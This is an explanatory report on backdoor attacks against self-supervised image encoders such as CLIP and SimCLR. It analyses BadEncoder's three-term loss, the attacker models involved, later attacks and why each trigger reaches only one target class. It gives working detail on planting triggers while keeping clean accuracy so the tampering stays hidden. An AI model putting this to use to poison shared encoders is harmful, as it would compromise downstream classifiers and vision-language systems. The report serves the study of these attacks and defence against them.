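# Backdoors in self-supervised image encoders, and why each target needs its own trigger

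## Image encoders, the classifiers built on them, and what a backdoor is

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into an embedding, which is a vector, or fixed-length list of numbers. In current models, an embedding has several hundred to a few thousand entries. A good encoder gives similar embeddings to pictures with similar content, so the embeddings of truck photographs lie close together, apart from those of horse photographs. A classifier that tells trucks from horses therefore needs far fewer labelled examples if it starts from embeddings instead of raw pixels. Training a good encoder takes more data and computing power than most organisations have, so they download one that a large company has released and build on it.

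An attacker can exploit this sharing by altering an encoder so that any picture with a chosen mark gets nearly the same embedding as pictures of a chosen class, while unmarked pictures keep roughly their original embeddings. Anyone who then builds a classifier on the encoder also gets the backdoor, even if their data is clean and their procedure is sound.

### How an encoder learns without labels

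Self-supervised learning trains an encoder on images, or on images with captions, that nobody has sorted into classes. One family of methods, contrastive learning, works by comparison: training draws the embeddings of related inputs together and drives those of unrelated inputs apart. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced a plain version of it under the name SimCLR. For each of the N pictures in a batch, SimCLR makes two altered views by cropping the picture at random, distorting its colours and blurring it. The encoder turns every view into an embedding, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps the embedding to a further vector z. For two views i and j of the same picture, the loss is

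$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The sum in the denominator runs over the other 2N − 1 views in the batch, which are the view's partner and 2(N − 1) views of other pictures. With a batch of 8,192 pictures, that means 16,382 views of other pictures. The fraction is the partner's share of this sum, and the loss approaches zero as the share approaches one. In practice, training raises the share both by turning the two views of one picture towards each other and by turning the views of other pictures away. The temperature τ is a positive constant, and a smaller value makes the loss more sensitive to differences in similarity. After training, the developer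 discards the projection head and keeps the encoder.

The formula does not include classes. Pictures of trucks end up near one another only because the features that survive cropping and recolouring tend to be the ones that identify a truck. But Chen and colleagues found that cropping alone gives poor embeddings. They suspect that the network then matches two crops by their colours, which are usually similar across a single photograph. Any feature that both views share will lower the loss, whether or not it matters to a human.

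CLIP applies the same idea to images and captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet, so that both map into a shared space. A batch of N pairs gives N² combinations of image and caption, of which N are correct. Training raises the cosine similarity of the N correct combinations and lowers that of the N² − N wrong ones. The loss averages two terms of the same form as SimCLR's loss, one for picking the right caption for each image and one for picking the right image for each caption.

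Both lines of work have continued. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a family of encoders trained on images alone, with the aim that one model can be reused for many tasks. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) adds several objectives to image-text training. As *BackdoorIDS* (2026) points out, encoders like these also process the images in large models used for conversations about pictures. A compromised encoder can therefore affect those models as well as classifiers.

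### Two ways to build a classifier

To build a classifier, a user runs labelled pictures through the encoder and trains a small model to predict each label from the picture's embedding. The encoder usually stays frozen. The small model can be a single linear layer. One trained on top of SimCLR reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with a thousand classes, matching a common network trained with labels from start to finish. Specialised fields still use this method. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) includes a test in which the largest DINOv3 encoder stayed frozen and only a classifier of about 2.1 million parameters was trained to classify chest X-rays. Some users also continue training the encoder's weights on their own data.

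With a text encoder, the user can build a zero-shot classifier, which needs no labelled pictures. The user writes a short description of each class, such as "A photo of a truck", and the text encoder embeds it. The classifier assigns a new picture to the class whose description embedding is closest to the picture's embedding by cosine similarity. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet with this method, though it does much worse on specialised material. In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) built a trained classifier and a zero-shot one on CLIP for a collection of German traffic signs. The trained classifier labelled 82% of the test images correctly, and the zero-shot classifier labelled 30% correctly.

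In both methods, the classifier's only input is the picture's embedding, and a backdoor exploits this. If f is the encoder and c is the classifier, a picture x gets the label c(f(x)). Two pictures with the same embedding therefore get the same label, whatever classifier is used. If the embeddings are only nearly equal, the labels still agree unless the boundary between two classes passes between the embeddings.

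### What a backdoor is

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular mark or pattern, called the trigger. An experiment by Jia and colleagues will serve as a running example. A user trains a classifier for 43 kinds of German traffic sign on an encoder that an attacker has altered. The classifier works as it should on ordinary pictures, but if someone pastes a white square into the bottom right corner of a picture, the classifier labels it as a priority sign, whatever the picture shows. The white square is the trigger, a picture with the square on it is a triggered image, and "priority sign" is the target class.

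The square covers about a tenth of the picture's area, so a person would notice it at once. But a user who tests the classifier only on unmarked pictures will find nothing wrong with its behaviour.

To plant this backdoor, the attacker needs a reference image and a shadow dataset. The reference image is an example of the target class, here a priority sign from the internet, and its embedding gives the attacker a location for that class in embedding space. The shadow dataset is a set of unlabelled images, which need not show traffic signs; in the running example, they are small photographs of animals and vehicles. The attacker adjusts the encoder's weights until shadow images with the white square have embeddings close to that of the reference image, while the embeddings of shadow images without it stay where they were. When the user trains a classifier on clean pictures of priority signs,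 it learns to assign the label "priority sign" to the region where the encoder now also places pictures with a white square. The user thus completes the backdoor unknowingly. The attack fails if the user's classifier misclassifies the reference image itself.

Backdoors in image classifiers predate those in self-supervised encoders. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a US traffic-sign detector that mistook more than 90% of stop signs for speed-limit signs when they carried a small sticker. They also retrained a backdoored US network on Swedish signs and found that the trigger still reduced accuracy, which was 75% on clean signs and 62% on marked ones, but did not steer the errors toward a particular class. Backdoors that survive transfer learning and still produce a class of the attacker's choosing date from 2019, when Yao, Li and colleagues, in *Regula Sub-rosa*, planted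 one in a general "teacher" network from which other people derive their own classifiers. In 2021, three groups backdoored self-supervised models at about the same time. Carlini and Terzis, in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, planted image-caption pairs in the training data of CLIP-style models; Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, planted unlabelled images; and Jia and colleagues edited the weights of finished encoders. The last two groups each claim to be the first in self-supervised learning, and Carlini and Terzis claim to be the first for models that combine images and text. Saha and colleagues describe the other two papers as concurrent with their own, which seems the fairest reading, though *The Platonic Defense* (2026) credits Carlini and Terzis with first showing that data poisoning can backdoor contrastive learning.

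### Who could attack

Recent work classifies attackers by what they can change. *FIDA* (2026), for instance, separates those who can only pollute a small part of the training data (data poisoning) from those who can change a trained encoder's weights (weight poisoning, which *FIDA* calls "model injection"). Jia and colleagues consider two attackers who change the weights.

One possible attacker is a dishonest encoder provider, which controls the training images, the training procedure and the final weights until release. It can use its own training data as the shadow dataset.

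The other attacker is a third party who downloads a clean encoder, alters it and republishes it, for example on GitHub. This attacker controls the copy's weights but may not have the original training data, in which case they have to assemble a shadow dataset from other sources. They also need people to use the altered copy instead of the original.

Neither attacker touches the data for the downstream task or the training of the downstream classifier. They must guess what the task will be, since a backdoor aimed at priority signs has no target class in a classifier for chest X-rays. Jia and colleagues also acknowledge that their attack works only against users who take an encoder from an untrusted source.

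An honest provider is no protection against the remaining attacker, who puts altered pictures on the web and waits for a provider to collect them. Saha and colleagues assume that this attacker has no control over how the provider trains the encoder and doesn't need to know its architecture or settings. The attacker cannot adjust the weights and can only expect that some of the pictures will end up in the training set. Captions give the attacker more influence, because a caption can tie a marked picture to a concept in words. Even so, Carlini and Terzis stress that this kind of attacker can at best influence where a picture lands in embedding space, and must then hope that somebody else's classifier mislabels it. They also assume that the attacker has no access to the downstream data or algorithm.

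Carlini and Terzis argue that nobody reviews web-scale collections by hand, which would let planted pictures in, and their attack needed about 300 planted pairs among three million. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes two ways to guarantee that malicious examples appear in such collections and checks their feasibility on ten popular ones. Its authors knew of no real attack of this sort at the time.

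### How to measure an attack

Four percentages describe the outcome of an attack. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on ordinary images of a classifier built on the unaltered encoder. Backdoored accuracy is the accuracy on ordinary images of a classifier built on the altered encoder. The attacker wants the two to be close, since a visible loss would reveal the tampering. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the classifier on the altered encoder assigns to the target class. The baseline success rate is that share when the encoder is unaltered, so it measures the effect of the white square without a backdoor.

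Jia and colleagues report all four. The table shows the running example alongside one of their tests on CLIP. In that test, a zero-shot classifier had to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers, and the target class was the digit zero.

| | Clean accuracy | Backdoored accuracy | Baseline success rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, trained classifier | 81.84% | 82.27% | 2.79% | 98.64% |
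| House-number digits, zero-shot classifier | 11.73% | 11.16% | 53.55% | 100.00% |

The attack on the digits has a slightly higher success rate than the attack on the traffic signs, but the backdoor accounts for much less of it. With an untouched encoder, the classifier already labeled more than half of the digits with a white square as zero, so the backdoor accounts for at most 46 percentage points, compared with almost 96 for the traffic signs. The digit classifier gets only 12% of clean digits right, where blind guessing among ten would get about 10%, so it probably answers "zero" for a large share of pictures with or without the square. Causing errors in a classifier this inaccurate is weak evidence that the attack works.

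Even a good classifier has a baseline above zero, because some test images do belong to the target class. On a set of ten everyday categories, a classifier trained on top of the unaltered CLIP encoder was right 97% of the time, and its baseline for "truck" was 10% because about one picture in ten shows a truck.

Figures from different papers are not always comparable. Saha and colleagues count false positives, which are pictures from other classes that the classifier assigns to the target class. A survey by Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, reports a success rate of over 90% for Carlini and Terzis's attack, without giving a baseline or the amount of poisoned data alongside it. Carlini and Terzis report a success rate of about 50% against zero-shot classifiers when one training pair in ten thousand is poisoned.

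## Analysis of the losses: how triggered images are moved and clean images held in place

To alter the encoder as in the traffic-sign example, the attacker needs a number that falls as the encoder gets closer to the intended behaviour. Jia and colleagues use a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L = L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$$

The coefficients λ1 and λ2 are positive constants, both 1 by default. The attacker starts with a copy of the clean encoder and changes its weights in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers L.

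### The three terms

Let f be the clean encoder, which never changes, and f′ the copy that the attacker alters. Let r be the reference image, D the shadow dataset, |D| the number of pictures in it, and x ⊕ e the picture x with the trigger e added. The function s is cosine similarity. With one trigger and one reference image, the terms are

$$L_0 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(x \oplus e),\, f'(r)\big)$$

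$$L_1 = -\,s\big(f'(r),\, f(r)\big)$$

$$L_2 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

L0 plants the backdoor. It is low when the embeddings of shadow images with the square point the same way as the reference image's embedding. L1 compares the reference image's embeddings under the altered and clean encoders, and is lowest when the embedding has not moved. L2 makes the same comparison for every shadow image without the square.

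Because of the minus signs, a perfect match scores −1 and a pair of opposite vectors scores +1, so L cannot fall below −3 when both coefficients are 1. If the attacker has several reference images for a class, L0 and L1 average over them. If the attacker has several triggers, the same averages include each trigger with its own reference images.

Both embeddings in L0 come from the altered encoder, so L0 falls whether the triggered images turn towards the reference image or the reference image turns towards them. Only the first helps the attacker, which is why Jia and colleagues count L1 as part of the attack's effectiveness rather than its concealment.

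At the start of training, f′ equals f, so L1 and L2 are already at their minimum of −1 and only L0 can decrease. The first steps therefore come from L0 alone. L1 and L2 begin to counteract those steps once they have moved the embeddings of the reference image or the clean shadow images.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose embeddings have only two entries, so each is an arrow in a plane, and the cosine similarity of two embeddings depends only on the angle between them. The clean encoder puts the reference image, a priority sign, at 0 degrees. The shadow dataset has two pictures, a horse at 90 degrees and a truck at 180. Adding the white square doesn't change the clean encoder's embeddings, so the horse with a square is also at 90 degrees and the truck with a square at 180.

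Before any alteration, the similarity between the triggered horse and the reference image is cos 90° = 0, and for the triggered truck it is cos 180° = −1. Their average is −0.5, so L0 is +0.5. Nothing has moved yet, so L1 and L2 are both −1, and the total is −1.5. The table compares this starting point with three possible outcomes of training.

| State of the encoder | L0 | L1 | L2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
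| Start: the square has no effect | +0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Intended: both triggered images at 0°, all else in place | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Drift: reference and triggered images all at 90° | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Collapse: every image at 0° | −1 | −1 | +0.5 | −1.5 |

In the drift case, L0 has its best possible value because the triggered images and the reference image coincide. But they coincide at 90 degrees, where the encoder puts horses. If the user's other priority signs are still near 0 degrees, the classifier will learn to assign the priority-sign label to images near 0 degrees, and a picture with a white square will get some other label. Only L1 penalizes the drift. Without it, drift and the intended solution would both score −2, and training would not favor either.

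Collapse is the opposite fault. The triggered images are where the attacker wants them and the reference image has not moved, so L0 and L1 are both −1. But the embeddings of the horse and the truck have moved to the same place, and no classifier can distinguish images that share an embedding. The horse's embedding has rotated by 90 degrees and the truck's by 180, which raises L2 to +0.5 and leaves the total loss no lower than it was before the attack.

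The coefficients λ1 and λ2 determine how much each fault raises the loss above that of the intended solution. Drift raises it by λ1, and collapse raises it by 1.5λ2. When Jia and colleagues removed the loss terms one at a time, they found that the attack needed all three.

The intended solution works only if the encoder gives a picture and its marked copy different embeddings. If it can't, L0 pulls the horse towards 0 degrees while L2 holds the same horse at 90. The best compromise puts the reference image at about 42 degrees, the horse at about 66 and the truck at about 111, for a total loss of roughly −2. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that if contrastive training had succeeded perfectly, so that every cropped or recoloured view of a picture got the same embedding, no alteration used in that training could serve as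 a trigger. Real encoders are not perfect, but the paper argues that alterations similar to those used in training are also hard to use as triggers.

Moving the triggered images and holding the clean ones in place compete for the same weights. A large network could in principle satisfy all three terms at once, and the size of the coefficients would then hardly matter, but in practice the size of λ2 does. Jia and colleagues found that the attack success rate held steady with λ1 as high as 10 but began to fall once λ2 exceeded about 1. They attributed the difference to the number of images in each term, since L2 covers a whole shadow dataset and L1 only a reference image or a few.

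### Why keeping the accuracy is not enough

To keep backdoored accuracy close to clean accuracy, L2 measures whether each shadow image's embedding still points in its old direction. This is a stricter requirement than preserving accuracy, which L2 cannot measure because the shadow images have no labels.

Rotating the whole plane of the intended solution by 90 degrees shows how much stricter. The priority sign and the triggered images are then at 90 degrees, the horse is at 180 and the truck at 270. The angles between images do not change, so a classifier trained on these embeddings is exactly as good, and the backdoor works perfectly. Yet L1 and L2 are both 0 and the total is −1, which is worse than the −1.5 of an encoder with no backdoor.

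The same holds in any number of dimensions. If the altered encoder outputs Qf(x), where Q is a rotation, then a linear classifier with weight matrix W on the old embeddings is equivalent to one with weight matrix WQᵀ on the new embeddings, because WQᵀQf(x) = Wf(x). Training on the new embeddings can find this equivalent classifier without anyone noticing the rotation. For trained classifiers, L1 and L2 therefore rule out many encoders that would also have worked for the attacker.

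The stricter rule is needed for zero-shot classifiers, which compare image embeddings with the output of a text encoder that the attacker does not change. Suppose the descriptions of a priority sign, a horse and a truck lie at 0, 90 and 180 degrees. After the quarter turn, the image of a priority sign lies exactly on the description of a horse, and the image of a horse on that of a truck. The classifier has no training step in which it could adapt. Jia and colleagues say they match the image embeddings to the original ones because the text embeddings stay fixed.

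Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so L2 does not penalize changes in an embedding's length. These changes do not affect a zero-shot classifier, because it also uses cosine similarity. If L2 reaches −1, every shadow image keeps its zero-shot label, whatever classes the user writes down. If the match is imperfect and an embedding turns by an angle δ, its angle to each description changes by at most δ. The label therefore stays the same as long as the best description was closer in angle than the runner-up by more than 2δ.

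One pair of results on CLIP fits this account. On ten everyday categories, accuracy fell from 97.1% to 96.7% for a trained classifier and from 94.6% to 92.8% for a zero-shot one. The zero-shot classifier cannot adjust to small shifts, so it would be expected to lose more. This is a single comparison, though, and the other two zero-shot tests are weak evidence because those classifiers were so inaccurate to begin with.

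### What a low loss leaves open

All three losses are computed from embeddings, without the user's classifier. Together, L0 and L1 move the embeddings of triggered images close to where the clean encoder placed the reference image. The classifier determines whether that location belongs to the target class. Jia and colleagues tested this with three photographs of trucks from the internet, using each as the only reference image for the target class "truck". The attack success rates were 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23%. The classifier built on the altered encoder classified the first photograph as a truck but misclassified the other two.

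The lowest success rate, 0.23%, is well below the baseline of about 10%, which means that even genuine trucks were no longer classified as trucks once the square was added. The backdoor was evidently working, but it sent images to the wrong class.

With all three photographs as reference images, the rate was 99.24%. Jia and colleagues conclude that the attack succeeds once the classifier recognises at least one of them, but the losses do not guarantee this. The summed similarity to several fixed directions is highest along their average direction, so L0 draws the triggered images towards the middle of the reference images, not towards the one that the classifier gets right. The middle happened to lie among the trucks in this test, but it might not if the reference images were more scattered.

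L2 directly holds only the shadow images in place, and other images stay put only to the extent that the encoder treats them like the shadow images. No term directly protects even the user's priority signs, because L1 covers only the one reference image. In the running example, accuracy on house-number digits rose from 58.5% to about 69% after the attack, though the shadow images show only animals and vehicles. The embeddings of the house numbers must have moved, because otherwise accuracy would have stayed about the same. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training gave the encoder better features for these pictures, many of which contain distracting digits.

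L0 has the same dependence, since the attacker trains on shadow images with a square and hopes for the same effect on traffic signs with a square. Jia and colleagues tested this by replacing the shadow dataset, 10,000 of the encoder's own training images, with 10,000 photographs of food. Accuracy on clean traffic signs was 82.2%, against 81.8% with the unaltered encoder, but the attack's success rate fell from 98.2% to 93.3% on traffic signs and from 98.3% to 84.8% on house numbers. At least on these tasks, the attack preserved clean behaviour on images unlike those in the shadow dataset, but the trigger's effect carried over less completely.

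L2 is also an average. If the feature vectors of 500 of the 50,000 shadow images turned by 90 degrees and the rest stayed still, L2 would rise only from −1 to −0.99. The features of a rare kind of image could therefore change greatly while L2 and overall accuracy barely changed.

### How later attacks preserve clean behaviour

Attacks now usually preserve clean behaviour by comparing the altered encoder with a fixed copy of the clean one. *Assimilation Matters* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoored encoders, gives the general objective as a term that draws triggered inputs to a target plus a weighted term that keeps ordinary inputs near their original embeddings. Its own tests are on text encoders. *FIDA* applies the approach to face encoders. It does no further SimCLR training during the attack, so only the comparison with the frozen clean encoder keeps the altered encoder close to its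 old behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues train the encoder with all three of BadEncoder's loss terms, weighted equally. Over six combinations of encoder and task, accuracy averaged 72.96% before the attack and 73.10% after it. The averages are close partly because drops in some combinations offset gains in others. For example, traffic-sign accuracy fell from 81.8% to 79.2% in one combination, while house-number accuracy rose from 55.4% to 58.6% in another.

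Other attacks change what the triggered images aim at, and with it the need for L1.

| Attack | Where triggered images go | What fixes the target | What preserves other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | The altered encoder's embedding of the reference image | L1 | Match with the clean encoder on shadow images |
| Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders for Large Vision* | The clean encoder's embedding of a target image | It cannot move | Match with the clean encoder on shadow images |
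| Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *DSBA* | The mean of the clean encoder's embeddings of three to five reference images | It cannot move | Match with the clean encoder on a set of clean images |
| Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BadBone* | A target label | The label itself | Correct labels on clean images |

Liu and Zhang's BadVision attacks models that generate text about images. The attacker wants the model to describe one particular target image whenever the trigger is present. The attack term compares f′(x ⊕ e) with f(r), where r is now the target image, instead of with f′(r). The clean encoder never changes, so f(r) is fixed, and triggered images can't drift away from it without increasing the loss. In the two-dimensional example, triggered images at 90 degrees would score 0 on this term instead of −1. Liu and Zhang's "performance maintenance" term has exactly the same form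 as L2.

Their experiments also show that including such a term in the objective does not ensure a good match. They ran both BadVision and an adapted BadEncoder on a CLIP encoder and measured the similarity between each clean picture's old and new embeddings. It averaged about 0.95 for BadVision (an angle of about 18 degrees) and 0.55 for BadEncoder (about 57 degrees). LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, correctly answered 78.5% of one benchmark's questions about trigger-free pictures with the clean encoder, 78.4% with the BadVision version and 37.7% with the BadEncoder version. On another encoder, EVA, both attacks had a similarity of about 0.88 and did about equally little harm.

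BadEncoder and BadVision preserve clean behaviour with the same formula, so something else must cause the gap on CLIP. Liu and Zhang suspect that CLIP has too little capacity to learn BadEncoder's backdoor and keep working normally. Limited capacity can't fully explain the gap, because BadVision did well on the same encoder. BadVision also adjusts the trigger before it alters the encoder, but the similarity was still about 0.95 when Liu and Zhang skipped this step. The fixed target and the training settings may each contribute, but their experiments do not separate the two.

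The result also contrasts with Jia and colleagues' own tests on CLIP, where trained classifiers lost less than half a percentage point. The tasks differ in how much information they need from the encoder. A model like LLaVA uses the encoder's internal output, which can contain more than 40,000 numbers, whereas a classifier uses a short embedding and needs only enough of it to separate a few classes. However, the poor BadEncoder figures come from a paper that proposes a competing attack.

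Wang and colleagues use a single alignment loss to move triggered images and hold clean ones in place. One half pulls triggered images toward the averaged target, and the other half is L2 computed on a set of clean images. The averaging makes explicit what several reference images already do in L0, and it makes the attack less dependent on the choice of a single image. But it has the same weakness, because the mean of several embeddings may fall outside the region that a classifier assigns to the class. When Wang and colleagues removed the alignment loss, the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 51.3% and accuracy on clean images fell from 84.2% to 60.3%. Because they removed both halves at once, it is unclear how much of either drop came from losing the match with the clean encoder.

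Wang and colleagues also describe a preservation coefficient that rises when clean embeddings drift too far from their old positions. It depends on the straight-line distance between the embeddings, so unlike L2 it responds to changes in their length. In the published formula, however, the default setting multiplies the coefficient by 1 + 0.01σ, where σ lies between 0 and 1, so the coefficient can rise by at most 1%. They credit the adaptive scheme as a whole with a gain of 3 to 5% in attack success, which is hard to reconcile with such small corrections.

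Yang and colleagues base their loss on predicted labels instead of matching embeddings. They attack models that users adapt through a visual prompt, a learned pattern added around every picture while the model stays frozen. The loss has one term for triggered images with the target label, one for clean images from the user's kind of task, and one for images from the model's original training set. Each term penalises the model for giving the correct or intended label a low probability. The loss doesn't limit how far the model's internal vectors move, as long as the model predicts these labels.

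This weaker requirement covers only accuracy, so it leaves the attacker more freedom, but the attacker needs more information. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who has labelled pictures similar to the user's and access to the original training data, whereas L2 needs only unlabelled pictures and a copy of the clean encoder. Labels also help preserve accuracy only on the tasks they describe. An attacker who doesn't know what people will build on the encoder cannot write such a loss for every task, but can still compare embeddings.

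## Analysis of the trigger: why one trigger reaches only one target

The attack described so far has one trigger and one target class. But a widely downloaded encoder ends up in many applications, and an attacker may want to attack several of them. Jia and colleagues therefore start from a list of pairs (Tᵢ, yᵢ), each consisting of a downstream task and a target class in that task, such as traffic-sign recognition and "priority sign". A task with three target classes appears in three pairs. For each pair, the attacker picks a trigger eᵢ and collects a set Rᵢ of reference images.

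With t pairs, the loss term that plants the backdoor becomes

$$L_0 = -\frac{1}{|D|\sum_{i=1}^{t} |R_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sum_{r \in R_i}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(x \oplus e_i),\, f'(r)\big)$$

As before, f′ is the altered encoder, D is the shadow dataset and s is cosine similarity. The loss pairs each trigger only with its own reference images, so no term makes the features of images carrying the priority-sign trigger more similar to those of trucks. Every reference image has the same weight, so a pair with three reference images counts three times as much as a pair with one.

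Jia and colleagues attacked three tasks through one encoder, with priority signs, the digit one and trucks as the target classes. Their triggers were a white, a green and a purple square, placed in different parts of the image. They assume that the attacker uses a separate trigger for each pair of task and target class. The reason for this rule is the geometry of embedding space.

### From one trigger to one label

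Training on L0 moves every picture with a given trigger towards the same reference embedding. If each triggered picture ends up within an angle δ of that embedding, any two of them lie within 2δ of each other, however different the pictures are. Jia and colleagues found that triggered test images from the downstream tasks were much more similar to the reference image under the altered encoder than under the clean one. So, to a good approximation, the altered encoder maps all pictures with that trigger to a single point p.

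A classifier c gives that point one label, c(p), so within one task the trigger produces the same label for nearly every picture. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) relies on the same effect in language models, altering the model so that it turns any text containing the trigger into one fixed vector.

A second task has its own classifier, which divides the same space along different boundaries. The traffic-sign classifier divides it into 43 regions and a house-number classifier divides it into 10, and p lies in one region of each. Neither classifier has a "none of the above" class, so the house-number classifier assigns p a digit. The white square therefore disrupts house-number classification too, but the attacker did not choose the digit.

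Whether the attacker can predict the digit depends on the training data near p. The user's clean priority signs lie near p, so a classifier that labels them correctly will normally label that area "priority sign". The house-number classifier probably had no training pictures there, so its label depends on how the boundaries between digits happen to extend into empty space.

*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) shows how unpredictable such labels can be. Its attack, NeuBA, maps inputs containing a given trigger to a fixed vector that the attacker picks without any class in mind. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers from the same altered model with different random seeds, and so different starting weights, and the label that a given trigger produced changed with the seed. They show this for BERT, a language model, and report similar results for an image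 network. These tests retrained the whole model, so the triggered vectors may have moved as well as the classifier's boundaries. Either way, the attacker learns the label only after the user has finished training.

A reference image removes much of this uncertainty. In *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) plotted the embeddings of a standard set of photographs in ten classes, along with dog pictures from the internet and NeuBA's fixed vectors. The downloaded dogs lay among the set's own dogs, but none of the fixed vectors did. The plot fits the argument, though it is only an illustration because it compresses hundreds of dimensions. An attacker can predict the label only for a class whose location they have already estimated, and each trigger leads to only one location.

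### How close one point can be to several targets

An attacker might instead aim one trigger between two targets, but there is a limit to how close it can come to both. The derivation of this limit is simple and original to this report.

Let a and b be the embeddings of two reference images, scaled to length 1, and let ρ be their cosine similarity, a·b. Let u be the embedding of the triggered images, also scaled to length 1. Its two similarities add up to

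$$u\cdot a + u\cdot b = u\cdot(a+b) \le \lVert a+b\rVert = \sqrt{2+2\rho}$$

The smaller of two numbers is never more than half their sum, so

$$\min(u\cdot a,\; u\cdot b) \le \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

The best u is the direction halfway between a and b, where both similarities equal the limit. If the reference embeddings are at right angles, ρ is 0 and the limit is √0.5, or about 0.71. The embeddings of triggered images are then 45 degrees from each target's reference embedding.

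The same steps work for k reference embeddings if every two of them have the same cosine ρ. Their sum has length √(k + k(k − 1)ρ), and the smallest of the k similarities is at most the average, which gives

$$\min_i\, u\cdot r_i \le \sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

For four targets at right angles to one another, the limit is √0.25 = 0.50, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The table shows how the limit changes with the number of targets and their similarity.

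| Number of targets | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.95 |

The limit is severe only when the targets are dissimilar, as trucks and priority signs probably are. With ρ = 0.9, triggered images can have a similarity of 0.95 with each target even when there are ten. But the classes are then so close together that a small error can put the triggered images in the wrong class.

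The limit also shows up in the loss. Suppose the attacker uses one trigger for two pairs whose reference embeddings are at right angles. If those embeddings stay fixed, L0 cannot fall below −0.71, and with both coefficients at 1, the total loss cannot fall below −2.71. With separate triggers, the total loss could reach −3.

The encoder can reduce the total a little further by moving the reference images towards each other, which raises ρ. This movement is the drift problem from the previous section. L1 penalises it, so the total is lowest, at about −2.85, when each reference image has turned 22.5 degrees, halfway towards the triggered images. This figure assumes that clean shadow images have not moved.

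### When a compromise point could still work

To be classified as the target, a point only has to lie in the target class's region. A similarity of 0.71 with that class is enough if every other class has less, so one compromise point could work for two tasks.

Take a classifier that works like a zero-shot one and picks the class whose direction has the highest cosine with the embedding. Let a be the direction of priority signs, b that of trucks, and u the direction halfway between them. Let a′ be the direction of another kind of traffic sign. The classifier prefers "priority sign" to this rival when u·a > u·a′, which simplifies to

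$$1 - a\cdot a' > b\cdot a' - b\cdot a$$

The left side is small when the encoder represents the two signs similarly. The right side is large when the rival sign resembles a truck more than the priority sign does. Suppose the two signs have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, and their cosines with trucks are 0.15 for the rival and 0 for the priority sign. The rival then scores 0.74 and the priority sign 0.71. With a trigger aimed straight at a, the priority sign would score 1 and the rival 0.9. The priority sign would also outscore any other rival, because no other direction has a cosine of 1 with a.

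A compromise has to pass this test against all 42 other signs, and a similar test against every class other than "truck" in the second task. It may well pass when the classes within each task are far apart, but this is uncertain with 43 kinds of sign, many of which differ only in a small symbol.

An attacker who knew both classifiers could do better than aim for the midpoint. Suppose both classifiers are linear, one with 43 classes and the other with 10. To get a chosen label from each, an embedding has to satisfy 42 + 9 = 51 linear inequalities. The embedding has 512 entries, far more than 51, and a solution always exists if the 51 directions involved are linearly independent. Geometry alone therefore does not rule out a shared trigger, though the encoder might be unable to produce the required embedding. The main obstacle is that the attacker in this threat model never sees either classifier.

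The argument also assumes that a trigger maps every image to the same place in feature space. This follows from L0, which treats all shadow images alike. A different loss could make the target depend on the image, so that a road sign with the trigger is assigned to one class and a house number with the same trigger to another. The image's content would then in effect be part of the trigger. To train such a backdoor, the attacker would need images resembling the inputs of each task, which BadEncoder does not require.

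There is little direct evidence on whether one trigger can reach more than one target. Jia and colleagues used three truck photographs at once and showed that a compromise point between them can lie in the right region, but all three photographs represented one class in one task. No published experiment seems to have aimed one trigger at unrelated, chosen classes in two tasks.

NeuBA comes closest. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues gave image models six triggers and tested them on three unrelated tasks with two classes each: organic or recyclable waste, cats or dogs, and two kinds of traffic sign. For each trained classifier, they first checked which label each trigger produced, then measured how reliably it did so. They report the best rate for each label across several random seeds. The triggers controlled the classifiers in all three tasks, but the attacker did not choose which label each trigger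 produced.

A rough calculation shows how likely triggers are to produce the attacker's chosen labels in two tasks by chance. Suppose that a trigger is equally likely to produce any label, independently in each task. If each task has two classes, a given trigger has a one-in-four chance of producing both chosen labels. The chance that at least one of six triggers does so is 1 − (3/4)⁶, or about 82%. If the tasks have 43 and 10 classes, the chance for six triggers drops to about 1.4%.

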